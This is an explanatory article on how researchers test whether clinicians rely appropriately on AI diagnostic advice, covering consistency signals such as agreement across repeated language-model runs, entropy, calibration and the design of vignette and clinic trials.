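# Testing whether clinicians trust AI advice appropriately, and what it costs them in effort

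## AI advice and the decision that remains with the clinician

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, warning or recommendation about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. Older systems follow hand-written rules, such as one that triggers an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, count a system as AI-based when it relies on patterns learned from data. Many recent systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Such a model can give different answers to the same question, so some designers show clinicians a consistency signal, which shows how stable an answer is across repeated runs, rewordings of the case or different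 models. Researchers want to know whether clinicians read these signals correctly, whether they then follow good advice and reject bad advice more often, and how much effort using the signals takes.

An emergency department doctor examining a breathless 74-year-old woman might suspect heart failure and be about to order a drug that removes fluid. If the decision-support system ranks pneumonia first, which would usually mean antibiotics, and shows "9 of 10 runs agreed" under its answer, the doctor has to decide whether that line is a reason to change the plan.

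Doctors often have to revise a pneumonia diagnosis even when no AI is involved. University of Utah Health (2024) described an analysis of more than 2 million hospital visits in which doctors later revised almost 40% of initial pneumonia diagnoses. A third of the patients who ended up with a pneumonia diagnosis had not received one on arrival. AI systems also misdiagnose breathless patients. In *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems the details of 200 such patients, half with heart failure and half with lung disease. The systems sorted between 69.0% and 86.5% of the patients correctly. Even the best one ranked another diagnosis first for 13 of the 100 patients with heart failure.

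"Nine of ten" is the share of runs in which one program, given one description of the patient, answered "pneumonia", not the probability that she has it. If the description leaves out her swollen ankles, all ten runs lack that information. The doctor would need to know how often the software gives such a stable "pneumonia" answer for patients who have pneumonia, and how often for patients who have heart failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the doctor's own examination puts heart failure at 70% and pneumonia at 30%, and that the patient has exactly one of the two. If the software gives the stable answer for 60% of pneumonia patients and 10% of heart failure patients, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises the probability of pneumonia to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. If it gives that answer for 30% of heart failure patients instead, the same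 result on the screen raises pneumonia only to 46%, and heart failure remains the better guess.

Either way, if the patient can wait, the sensible next step is probably a test that separates the two conditions, such as an ultrasound of the heart. Asking doctors is unlikely to show whether they actually do this, so researchers have to watch them make decisions, with and without the signal, on cases where the researchers know the right answer.

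### Why the same question can get different answers

A large language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely fragment, and at zero the software always picks that one. A different word early in the answer can lead to a different diagnosis.

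Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the main reasons. Providers process many users' requests together, and the mix in a batch can alter the arithmetic slightly, which is enough to change which of two almost equally probable text fragments the model picks. A provider may also replace a model without changing its name. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) reports that three models given a clinical task at temperature zero differed markedly in how far they reproduced their own prescriptions.

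The apparent size of the variation depends on the measure. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on two sets of clinical questions. The overall score had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, but all five runs gave the same final answer to only 71% to 75% of the questions in one set and 30% to 42% in the other, depending on how the model got its information. An answer there can be a list of diagnoses, so a single changed item breaks the match. Still, a hospital that looks only at the average score may miss variation that affects a doctor treating one patient. Single judgements can also flip. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), five same-day runs of one prompt about a device document produced two opposite verdicts and three answers that the matter could not be determined.

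Other tasks show the reverse. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) put 50 medical ethics dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each. The typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs on 82% of the dilemmas. How much a model's answers varied had almost no relation to how much 25 physicians disagreed (the average correlation was −0.005). These dilemmas have no single right answer, so the result is not direct evidence about correctness. It does suggest that a model can routinely give the same answer in nine of ten runs, on hard cases as much as on easy ones.

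### How researchers watch doctors decide, and how to read their numbers

The cheapest method is the vignette study. *Program on high value cost-conscious education in intensive care* defines a vignette as a brief written history of a fictitious patient in a realistic situation. Researchers can vary one detail between vignettes and see whether the clinician's decision changes. They can also make the AI wrong on purpose, which would be hard to justify with a real patient. Jabbour and colleagues used vignettes to study nearly the same choice as the one above. The Hospitalist reported that they showed hospital clinicians nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and scored the clinicians' diagnoses of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways.

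In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to groups that do or don't get the thing under test. With enough participants, the groups resemble each other in everything else, including unmeasured traits, so a difference in results is probably due to the thing under test. A vignette study can also be a randomised trial. Jabbour and colleagues ran one in which they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI predictions and 231 to see no explanations.

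Researchers running trials with real patients also have to decide whom to randomise. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language-model system at 16 clinics in Kenya. They randomised 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, so each patient's group depended on which clinician they saw. Randomising patients instead would require clinicians to return to their unaided habits right after using the system, which is unrealistic.

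*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial closest to the opening case. The team gave 72 physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically serious errors. One group also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The team derived the rating and traffic light from three other readings by models of different families. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

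The 95% confidence interval reflects the uncertainty from testing these 72 physicians rather than others. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. In practice, people read the interval as the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. Zero lies outside this range, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the result. But the trial is compatible with both a gain of 1.4 points, which would hardly matter, and a gain of 13.9, which would matter a lot. The interval also doesn't account for differences between vignettes and real patients.

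Trials with a yes-or-no outcome often report an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it, and a ratio of 1 means that the two groups have the same odds. In Kenya, treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the AI and for 94 of the 4,654 others. The odds were therefore 102/4,591 and 94/4,560, a ratio of 1.08, which is slightly worse with the AI. Agweyu and colleagues report a ratio of 0.77, which favors the AI, after adjusting for clinic and clinician. The adjustment matters because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The confidence interval for the adjusted ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, includes 1, so the trial did not establish an effect, though a modest benefit remains possible.

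An odds ratio approximates a ratio of risks only when the outcome is rare. The same trial found an odds ratio of 1.71 for recording an appropriate treatment plan. A rise from 50% to 63% would produce that ratio, so it does not mean there were 71% more appropriate plans.

### From an answer on the screen to a patient who does better

An accurate answer helps the patient only if it changes their care. Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, describes an information value chain in which a clinician interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision and alters the care, which changes the patient's outcome. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, apply this chain to AI and point out that AI researchers often concentrate on the output, which is only the start of the chain. For the AI to help the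 woman in the emergency department, the doctor has to notice the word "pneumonia", doubt the first diagnosis, and order the scan or the antibiotics, and the woman has to recover better than she would have without the AI's answer.

The benefit of advice can be lost at any step before it reaches the patient. Coiera analyses a system that gave heart rehabilitation teams feedback on the quality of their care. Of 1,000 indicators that the teams looked at, 614 carried useful information about a problem. The teams decided to act on 379 and completed the change for 31, and no patient outcome changed. Coiera argues that a better feedback tool would not have helped, because the loss came after the teams had decided to act, when they needed resources and leadership to carry out the changes.

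Much of the accuracy of AI advice can be lost before clinicians give their answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through vignettes. Physicians with a language model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

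*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a better result with 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with a model. But when a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician took the advice only 64.3% of the time. The Kenyan trial shows a gap at a later step, between treatment plans, which improved, and treatment failures, which did not clearly fall.

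### The argument for showing the signal

The case for putting "9 of 10 runs agreed" on the screen has to travel the same chain. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

1. Consistency tracks correctness: stable answers are right more often than unstable ones.
2. Clinicians understand the signal.
3. They change their decisions in the right direction because of it.
4. The extra effort is affordable.
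5. The benefit survives in real care and reaches patients.

Researchers don't need clinicians to test whether a model's consistent answers are more likely to be correct. They can run the model repeatedly on cases with known answers and compare its accuracy when its answer stays the same with its accuracy when it changes. Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2, a small model, chose the same wrong option under all five phrasings of a question on 77 of 200 medical exam questions. Stronger models may do this much less often, but every such case would falsely reassure clinicians by presenting a wrong answer as highly reliable.

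Testing whether clinicians understand the signal requires a different study, in which researchers show them the signal and ask what it means, for instance how many of a hundred such answers they expect to be right. A doctor who says "ninety" because 90% of the runs agreed has mistaken agreement for the probability that the answer is right, and that estimate may be badly off even if the signal is good.

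A randomised vignette study with both right and wrong advice is the natural way to measure how a display changes decisions. The wrong advice is essential because a display can simply make the AI more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who were wrong adopted correct advice 34% of the time when it came without a supporting citation and 77% when it had one. Physicians who were right resisted incorrect advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% with one. If only the results for correct advice had been counted, citations would have looked like a success. Telling clinicians that "nine of ten runs agreed" could easily make wrong advice more persuasive in the same way.

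Measuring effort requires recording both the time clinicians take and some measure of strain. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer to complete them. In the Kenyan clinics, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes, so a two-minute check would take up almost a fifth of it.

Only a study in working clinics can show that the benefit lasts and reaches patients, and such studies are scarce. Jackson and colleagues searched the literature up to May 2025 for studies with at least 30 clinicians that examined what makes AI decision support effective. Of the 45 they found, two took place in real care, and two examined the effect of showing clinicians the AI's level of certainty.

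A signal might help patients even if nobody understood it, because it could make doctors slow down whatever it showed. But a plain reminder to think twice might have the same effect without the ten runs.

A single large trial of patient outcomes could in principle test the whole argument at once, but if it found no benefit, it wouldn't show which premise had failed. Coiera argues that a missing benefit at the end of the chain can be understood only in light of the earlier steps. The number of patients needed is another obstacle. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting modest differences in rare events, such as deaths or hospital admissions in primary care, would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they enrolled.

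## Consistency signals and what they say about an answer

The first premise was that stable answers are right more often than unstable ones. Whether that is true depends partly on how stability is measured. A program can run one model many times, reword the case, query several models, or take a score from a single answer, and each method misses different errors.

### Ways to put a number on an answer

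Suppose the software runs the breathless woman's case ten times. Seven answers mean pneumonia, two mean heart failure and one means a blood clot in the lung. *Agreement across repeated runs* is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, here 0.7. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the long-run share. If nine of ten runs agree, the 95% confidence interval for that share is from about 55% to almost 100%.

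Agreement ignores how the other three answers are spread. *Entropy* takes the spread into account. If pᵢ is the share of runs that gave answer i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For this patient, H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Entropy is zero when all runs agree and higher when the answers are more scattered. Splits of 7 and 3 or of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would also give agreement of 0.7, but their entropies would be 0.61 and 0.94.

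The program has to decide which answers are the same before it can count them. For example, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis. *Semantic entropy* is entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. A second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Suppose four of the seven pneumonia answers read "pneumonia" and three read "infection of the lung tissue". Counting by wording would lower agreement to 0.4 and raise the entropy to 1.28 nats, although the diagnosis is the same. On multiple-choice questions, which most of the research uses, the program can group answers by option letter.

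*Stability under rewording* is the share of rewritten versions of a case that get the same answer as the original. If the original answer is pneumonia and two of three rewordings also get that answer, stability is 0.67. *Agreement between models* is the share of models that give the most common answer. Researchers can compute an entropy over models in the same way.

The remaining two signals don't need repeated runs. *Token probability* summarises the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (fragments of text) in its answer, often as their average logarithm, (1/T) Σ ln pₜ for T tokens. It partly measures how predictable the wording was, so a correct diagnosis in an unusual phrase can score low. *Self-stated confidence* is the rating the model outputs when prompted for its confidence, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

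### Ranking answers and putting a percentage on them

A signal can be good in two separate ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the signal's percentages match how often the answers are right. If a signal is well calibrated, answers marked "80%" are right 80% of the time.

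An invented example shows what a fairly typical signal can do. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The software labels each answer as having high or low agreement:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 720 | 100 | 820 | 88% |
| Low agreement | 80 | 100 | 180 | 44% |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

Agreement is a useful signal here, since answers with high agreement are right twice as often as those with low agreement. But 100 of the 200 errors have high agreement, which is falsely reassuring in half of all errors. Of the 180 answers with low agreement, 80 are right, so 44% of the warnings are needless.

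The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The right answer has high agreement and the wrong one low agreement in 45% of pairs (0.9 × 0.5), and the two tie in another 50%. The AUROC is therefore 0.45 + 0.25, or 0.70.

The label is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Without the label, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1. High agreement raises them to 7.2 to 1, less than a doubling, while low agreement cuts them to 0.8 to 1, a fivefold drop.

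The label's meaning also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones still show high agreement, but the model gets only 500 of 1,000 harder questions right. Then 64% of high-agreement answers are right, instead of 88%. If a better model gets 950 right, 97% of high-agreement answers are right, but 95 of the 120 warnings flag right answers. Improving the model therefore makes a warning less likely to flag a wrong answer, even though the signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

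Calibration is easier to repair. Suppose the screen showed "95% sure" for high agreement and "60% sure" for low agreement. These figures are 7 and 16 points too high. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated and actual accuracy weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 0.087. Replacing the labels with "88%" and "44%" would bring the ECE almost to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.70. A hospital with enough checked cases could make that correction itself, but relabelling would not help it find the 100 errors with high agreement. Good calibration alone is of little use, because a screen that showed "80%" next to every answer would be perfectly calibrated but would not help a doctor decide which answer to doubt.

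Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both properties, so it can improve through better labels or better ranking.

### How well agreement across runs ranks answers

Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues tested the premise in a preregistered analysis, *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (2026). They had seven open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, answer each question ten times, and they measured the entropy of the answers. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long patient records, the AUROC was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.75). On MIMIC-IV-ED, where the models predicted where an emergency patient would go next, it was 0.56 (0.53 to 0.58), barely better than chance.

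The agreement figures explain the gap. On LongHealth, agreement was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. On the emergency records it was 0.83 and 0.79, so the wrong answers were nearly as stable as the right ones. One plausible reason is that the emergency records leave out some of what decides where a patient goes, such as whether anyone is at home to help, so every run lacks the same information.

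When Eryılmaz and colleagues withheld the half of the answers with the least agreement across ten runs, accuracy on the rest rose by 10.2 percentage points on LongHealth and 4.3 on the emergency records. That is a useful gain, but it leaves half the questions unanswered. Taking a majority vote over the same ten runs changed accuracy by only 0.15 points, so almost all the benefit of running the model ten times came from seeing where the runs disagreed.

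*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared several signals using ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. The answer options were shuffled before every run so that a model that tended to pick option A would not look stable for that reason alone. Entropy over ten runs did best overall on both discrimination and calibration, and the paper notes that earlier work on older models had suggested the same.

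Their results also show how much the two properties can diverge. In one set of runs, the small model Llama-3.2-3B answered only 42% of the questions correctly, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B answered 77% correctly. The models' AUROCs were almost the same, 0.87 and 0.86, because the small model's many wrong answers varied widely. But the small model's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the larger one. A hospital that chose a model by AUROC alone could pick one that answers most questions incorrectly.

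Entropy's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones also varied by specialty. GPT-4.1 was right on about 90% of questions in both cardiology and gastroenterology, but the AUROC of its entropy was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. With 145 questions per specialty, these two AUROCs each rest on about 15 errors, so some of the difference may be chance. In speech-language pathology, where the model got only 31% right, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

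In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran four commercial image-reading models 20 times each on 94 quiz cases. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on MedQA, a large set of medical exam questions. The table gives the AUROC of each signal in these studies.

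| Model and task | Agreement or entropy across runs | Self-stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, LongHealth (Eryılmaz and colleagues) | 0.73 | – | – |
| Seven open models, emergency records (Eryılmaz and colleagues) | 0.56 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, six common specialties (Testoni and Calixto) | 0.84 | – | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ultrasound (Han and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.53 | – |
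| GPT-5, ultrasound (Han and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.72 | – |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, ultrasound (Han and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.71 | – |
| GPT-4o, ultrasound (Han and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.60 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions (Wang and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Agreement does better than chance in most rows, so the premise tends to hold. But the signal's strength ranges from almost nothing to fairly good, and results for one model or task can't be assumed to apply to another. A hospital that switches to a new model therefore has to measure the signal again. The ultrasound figures are imprecise because they come from only 94 cases. For GPT-4o, the confidence interval for agreement runs from 0.46 to 0.69, which includes no discrimination.

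The ultrasound study doesn't show whether agreement is a better signal than the model's stated confidence. Agreement did much better for Gemini 3 Pro, but about the same as stated confidence for the other three models. Han and colleagues got the highest AUROC for three of the four models by multiplying the share of runs that gave an answer by the model's average stated confidence in it. If the seven pneumonia runs stated 80% on average, the combined score would be 0.7 × 80, or 56. This score's AUROC was 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.77 for GPT-5. However, they devised the score on the same 94 cases, and its confidence intervals overlap with those of agreement alone, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

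In that study, agreement among 9 of 10 runs did not reliably mean a 90% chance that the answer was correct. For GPT-5, the share of runs that agreed had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21, so it differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. The combined score reduced the ECE to 0.10. For GPT-4o, every signal had an ECE of at least 0.36.

Token probability is the least dependable of the signals. The value of 0.40 for Qwen3-8B is worse than chance, so the model tended to give its wrong answers higher probabilities than its right ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that the direction can reverse within one model, with higher probability going with right answers when reasoning mode was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A designer who tested the score in one mode and shipped the product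 in the other would be showing doctors a score that means the opposite of what the test found.

Signals based on repeated runs take more processing time than single-run signals. Twenty runs of GPT-5 took a mean of 29 minutes per ultrasound case, though Han and colleagues found that about ten runs were enough, and software can do them in parallel. Testoni and Calixto tried a single-run alternative for models that write out their reasoning. They counted the tokens, the self-directed questions and the occurrences of the word "Wait", and fitted a formula to predict correctness from the three counts. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, this gave an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.84 from ten runs.

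### Errors that repeat

All runs of a model on one case draw from the same probability distribution, so more runs measure the spread of answers more precisely but can't show whether the most likely answer is true. If a model has a 95% chance of wrongly writing "pneumonia" because the case description leaves out the patient's swollen ankles, then about 95 of 100 runs will agree, and a thousand runs won't expose the mistake. The same happens if the model learned a common misconception from its training data.

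Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) strictly defined this kind of mistake in *Too Consistent to Detect*. A model's wrong answer at temperature zero is a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. They studied general knowledge and science questions rather than medical ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied between runs and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. A value at or below 0.5 would be expected from the definition, because self-consistent errors have an entropy of about zero, the best possible score, and some right answers score worse.

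Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If that pattern holds for medical questions, the errors of better models will be harder to catch by repeating the question, and a growing share of them will be falsely reassuring because the answer stays the same.

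Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens on medical questions. Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in all eight samples on 746 MedQA questions, 59% of the set. It was wrong on 100 of them, or 13.4%, which is close to the 12% in the invented example. A medically trained model of the same size was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous answers. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions on which Qwen3-8B did little better than guessing, 79.0% of its unanimous answers were wrong. A doctor who saw "Eight of eight runs agreed" beside Qwen3-8B's answers would therefore have been shown answers that were right 87% of the time on MedQA but 21% of the time on MedXpertQA.

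Some systems are designed to produce agreement. In the one that Wang and colleagues studied, if the eight answers differ, the program looks up evidence and asks again, with an instruction to converge, until all eight match or eight rounds have passed. Nearly all final answers had full agreement, so the final count no longer separated right from wrong (AUROC 0.51). Agreement in the first round, before the program pushed for convergence, had an AUROC of 0.68. A signal based on the final vote would be worthless, and a doctor could not tell from the screen which vote the signal reported.

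Reasoning seems to make wrong answers match more often. Althoubi used two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so each model could be compared with itself. The measure was the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question match. For the breathless woman, if heart failure is correct, the eight wrong runs are seven for pneumonia and one for a clot, so the probability is (7 × 6)/(8 × 7), or 0.75. If pneumonia is correct, the three wrong runs give a probability of 1/3.

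Switching reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across five sets of non-medical questions. On one set of hard science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. So a reasoning model is likely to give doctors fewer wrong answers, but each wrong answer is more likely to have high agreement among the samples.

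### Changing the wording, the model or the evidence

Repeating a question can't expose an error the system makes every time, so something has to change between runs. The smallest change is to reword the case. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that four systems for reading pathology slides changed 8% to 23% of their answers when researchers only paraphrased the question. Their accuracy did not measurably change, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A test that measures only accuracy would miss these changes.

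A fair test requires rewordings that keep the medical meaning, which is hard to check automatically. Programs that measure overall text similarity rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as very similar. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) therefore generated ten candidate rewordings for each of 200 questions and kept only those where the original and the new version implied each other. A language model then judged the remaining versions, and a clinical expert audited them. Among 16 open models, those with medical training were not consistently more stable than general ones. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answers, so a confidence score would be a poor substitute for rewording the case.

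*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) checked its reworded triage cases against clinicians' judgment, keeping only those on which most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewording. On one task, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the text took on an uncertain tone, so a worried patient and a calm one with the same symptoms could get different advice.

These studies show that wording affects a model's answers, but an answer that stays the same when the question is reworded can still be wrong. Gemma 2, the small model described earlier, often chose the same wrong option however the question was phrased.

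Asking a different model is a bigger change, and it seems to expose more errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B, from another company, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that when one model's own runs agreed, different models disagreed more if the answer was wrong. In their tests of five small models on ten tasks, adding disagreement between models to disagreement between runs improved the ranking of answers. This is a good reason to build a signal from models of different families, as Qazi and colleagues did for their trial with physicians.

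The advantage depends on the models making their mistakes independently, and they may not if they share a source of evidence. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 169 radiology questions. The models saw only the question in one condition, while in the other they all also received the same report, compiled by a program from a radiology reference collection.

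Without the report, agreement between models was a good guide to whether the majority answer was right. A median of 88% of the models agreed with the majority answer when it was right, compared with 56% when it was wrong. With the report, the models agreed more (the median entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.13) and the average share of models that were right rose from 74% to 81%. But the majority was wrong on 20 questions, up from 16, and the number of questions on which at least 80% of the models agreed and fewer than 40% were right rose from one to three. These counts are too small to show that the report made wrong majorities more common, but they do show that average accuracy and agreement can both rise without wrong majorities becoming less common. Many products look up guidelines before they answer, and if several models read the same guideline extract, their agreement partly reflects what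 the extract says.

Wang and colleagues instead tried to change the model's unanimous answers by having the system search for evidence against each one and then asking all eight samples again. Wrong answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases, depending on the question set, and right answers in 3.3% to 5.5%. The changes depended on the new evidence, since merely telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers.

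In a version of the test with neutral instructions, 12.0% of the 100 wrong MedQA answers changed, compared with 3.6% of the 646 right ones. That difference is encouraging, but because there were many more right answers, about 23 right answers changed and only about 12 wrong ones. If the software showed a warning whenever an answer changed, roughly two warnings in three would be needless, and 88 of the 100 wrong answers would get no warning.

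### Two findings that seem to contradict the premise

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report that among ten leading models, the more consistent ones reproduced more of the clinical errors in a physician-validated collection. To measure consistency, they asked a model to produce something with a given property, such as a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is "none of the above", and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. This is different from agreement across runs. Because the comparison is between models, it bears on which model a hospital should buy. It doesn't show whether one model's answers are more reliable when nine of ten runs agree than when six do, which could also be true.

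Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, found a negative correlation of −0.466 between answer consistency and a measure of faithfulness, that is, whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that determined its answer. They put 150 MedQA questions to six models. To measure consistency, they ran each question ten times and took the share of runs with the same answer. To measure faithfulness, they had the model name the clinical concepts behind its answer, deleted the mentions of one concept at a time from the question, and asked again. The causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose deletion changed the answer:

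CFS = (number of cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer) / (number of cited concepts)

In one of their cases, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not. In all, three of the five deletions changed the answer, so the score was 0.6. The average score across all models and questions was only 0.233.

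The correlation means that the more consistently a model answered, the fewer of its cited concepts passed this test. It does not mean that consistent answers were wrong more often. In the same data, right answers had a lower average score (0.21) than wrong answers (0.40), and the more consistent models were also more accurate. MedGemma-27B had an average consistency of 0.96 and got 87% right, while OpenBioLLM-8B had an average consistency of 0.73 and got 55% right.

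Part of the correlation probably comes from the way the test works. If the breathless woman has a fever, a cough and a shadow on her chest X-ray, a model can still answer pneumonia after any one of these findings is deleted, and so would a good doctor. The answer is stable because the evidence overlaps, yet the test counts each finding as a concept that made no difference. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave redundant clues in place. An unstable answer, however, can change even when nothing is deleted. With a split of 7, 2 and 1, a fresh run would give an answer other than pneumonia 30% of the time. If the model samples at random during the test, chance alone would give that case a score of about 0.3, above the study's average.

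The finding still matters to a doctor who checks a stable answer by reading the reasons given for it. If the model's output is "pneumonia, because of the fever", the fever may not have influenced the answer, so confirming that the patient has a fever is weak evidence that the model weighed the case sensibly. High agreement doesn't remove that doubt, because it measures only whether the final answers match.

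Bolla and colleagues extend the warning to agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. This low overlap is weak evidence that two models reached the diagnosis by different routes, because when one model answered the same question repeatedly, its runs shared only about 3% to 13% of their concepts. Much of the mismatch between models may therefore come from which concepts a model happens to list and how it words them.

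## Trust, reliance and how to tell whether they are appropriate

An agreement signal that ranks answers only moderately well can help a doctor who gives it the right weight and harm one who gives it too much. Telling these doctors apart is hard, partly because people use the word "trust" both for what a doctor thinks of the software and for what the doctor does with it. Campagner and colleagues follow the distinction Lee and See drew in 2004. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system is competent and reliable, while reliance is a behaviour, the decision to follow or override a recommendation.

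Trust and reliance can differ. The doctor treating the breathless woman may think highly of the software but reject its diagnosis of pneumonia and treat her for heart failure, because her swollen ankles seem stronger evidence than the software's good record. A colleague who thinks the software is poor may still accept that diagnosis at four in the morning with a full waiting room.

Trust calibration is how closely a doctor's trust matches the software's reliability, both on average and case by case. In the invented set of 1,000 answers, a doctor might give every answer an 80% chance of being right. That estimate would be correct on average, but 8 percentage points too low for answers with high agreement and 36 points too high for those with low agreement. A consistency signal might correct these errors, but quoting the software's average accuracy would not.

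### What a trust questionnaire can show

Researchers usually measure trust in medical AI by asking people about their attitudes. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Forty-one of these used self-report, such as survey questions. Seventeen measured behaviour, and only six used a calibration measure, such as how often people's trust was appropriate (some studies used several methods).

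*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) describes the main questionnaires. Older scales measure trust in automation of any kind. The Trust in AI Scale (TAIS) covers qualities such as ability, integrity and transparency, and combines the answers into an overall trust score. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) gives separate scores for how well users think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. A propensity-to-trust scale measures how readily someone trusts AI systems in general. Researchers usually give it before participants see the product, so they can account for participants who would trust almost any AI system.

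Scores on a trust scale don't correspond to particular levels of accuracy, so if doctors give a system 4.2 out of 5 on average, nobody can tell whether it deserves 4.2 or 3.1. A single score for the whole system also can't show whether doctors trust its stable answers more than its unstable ones.

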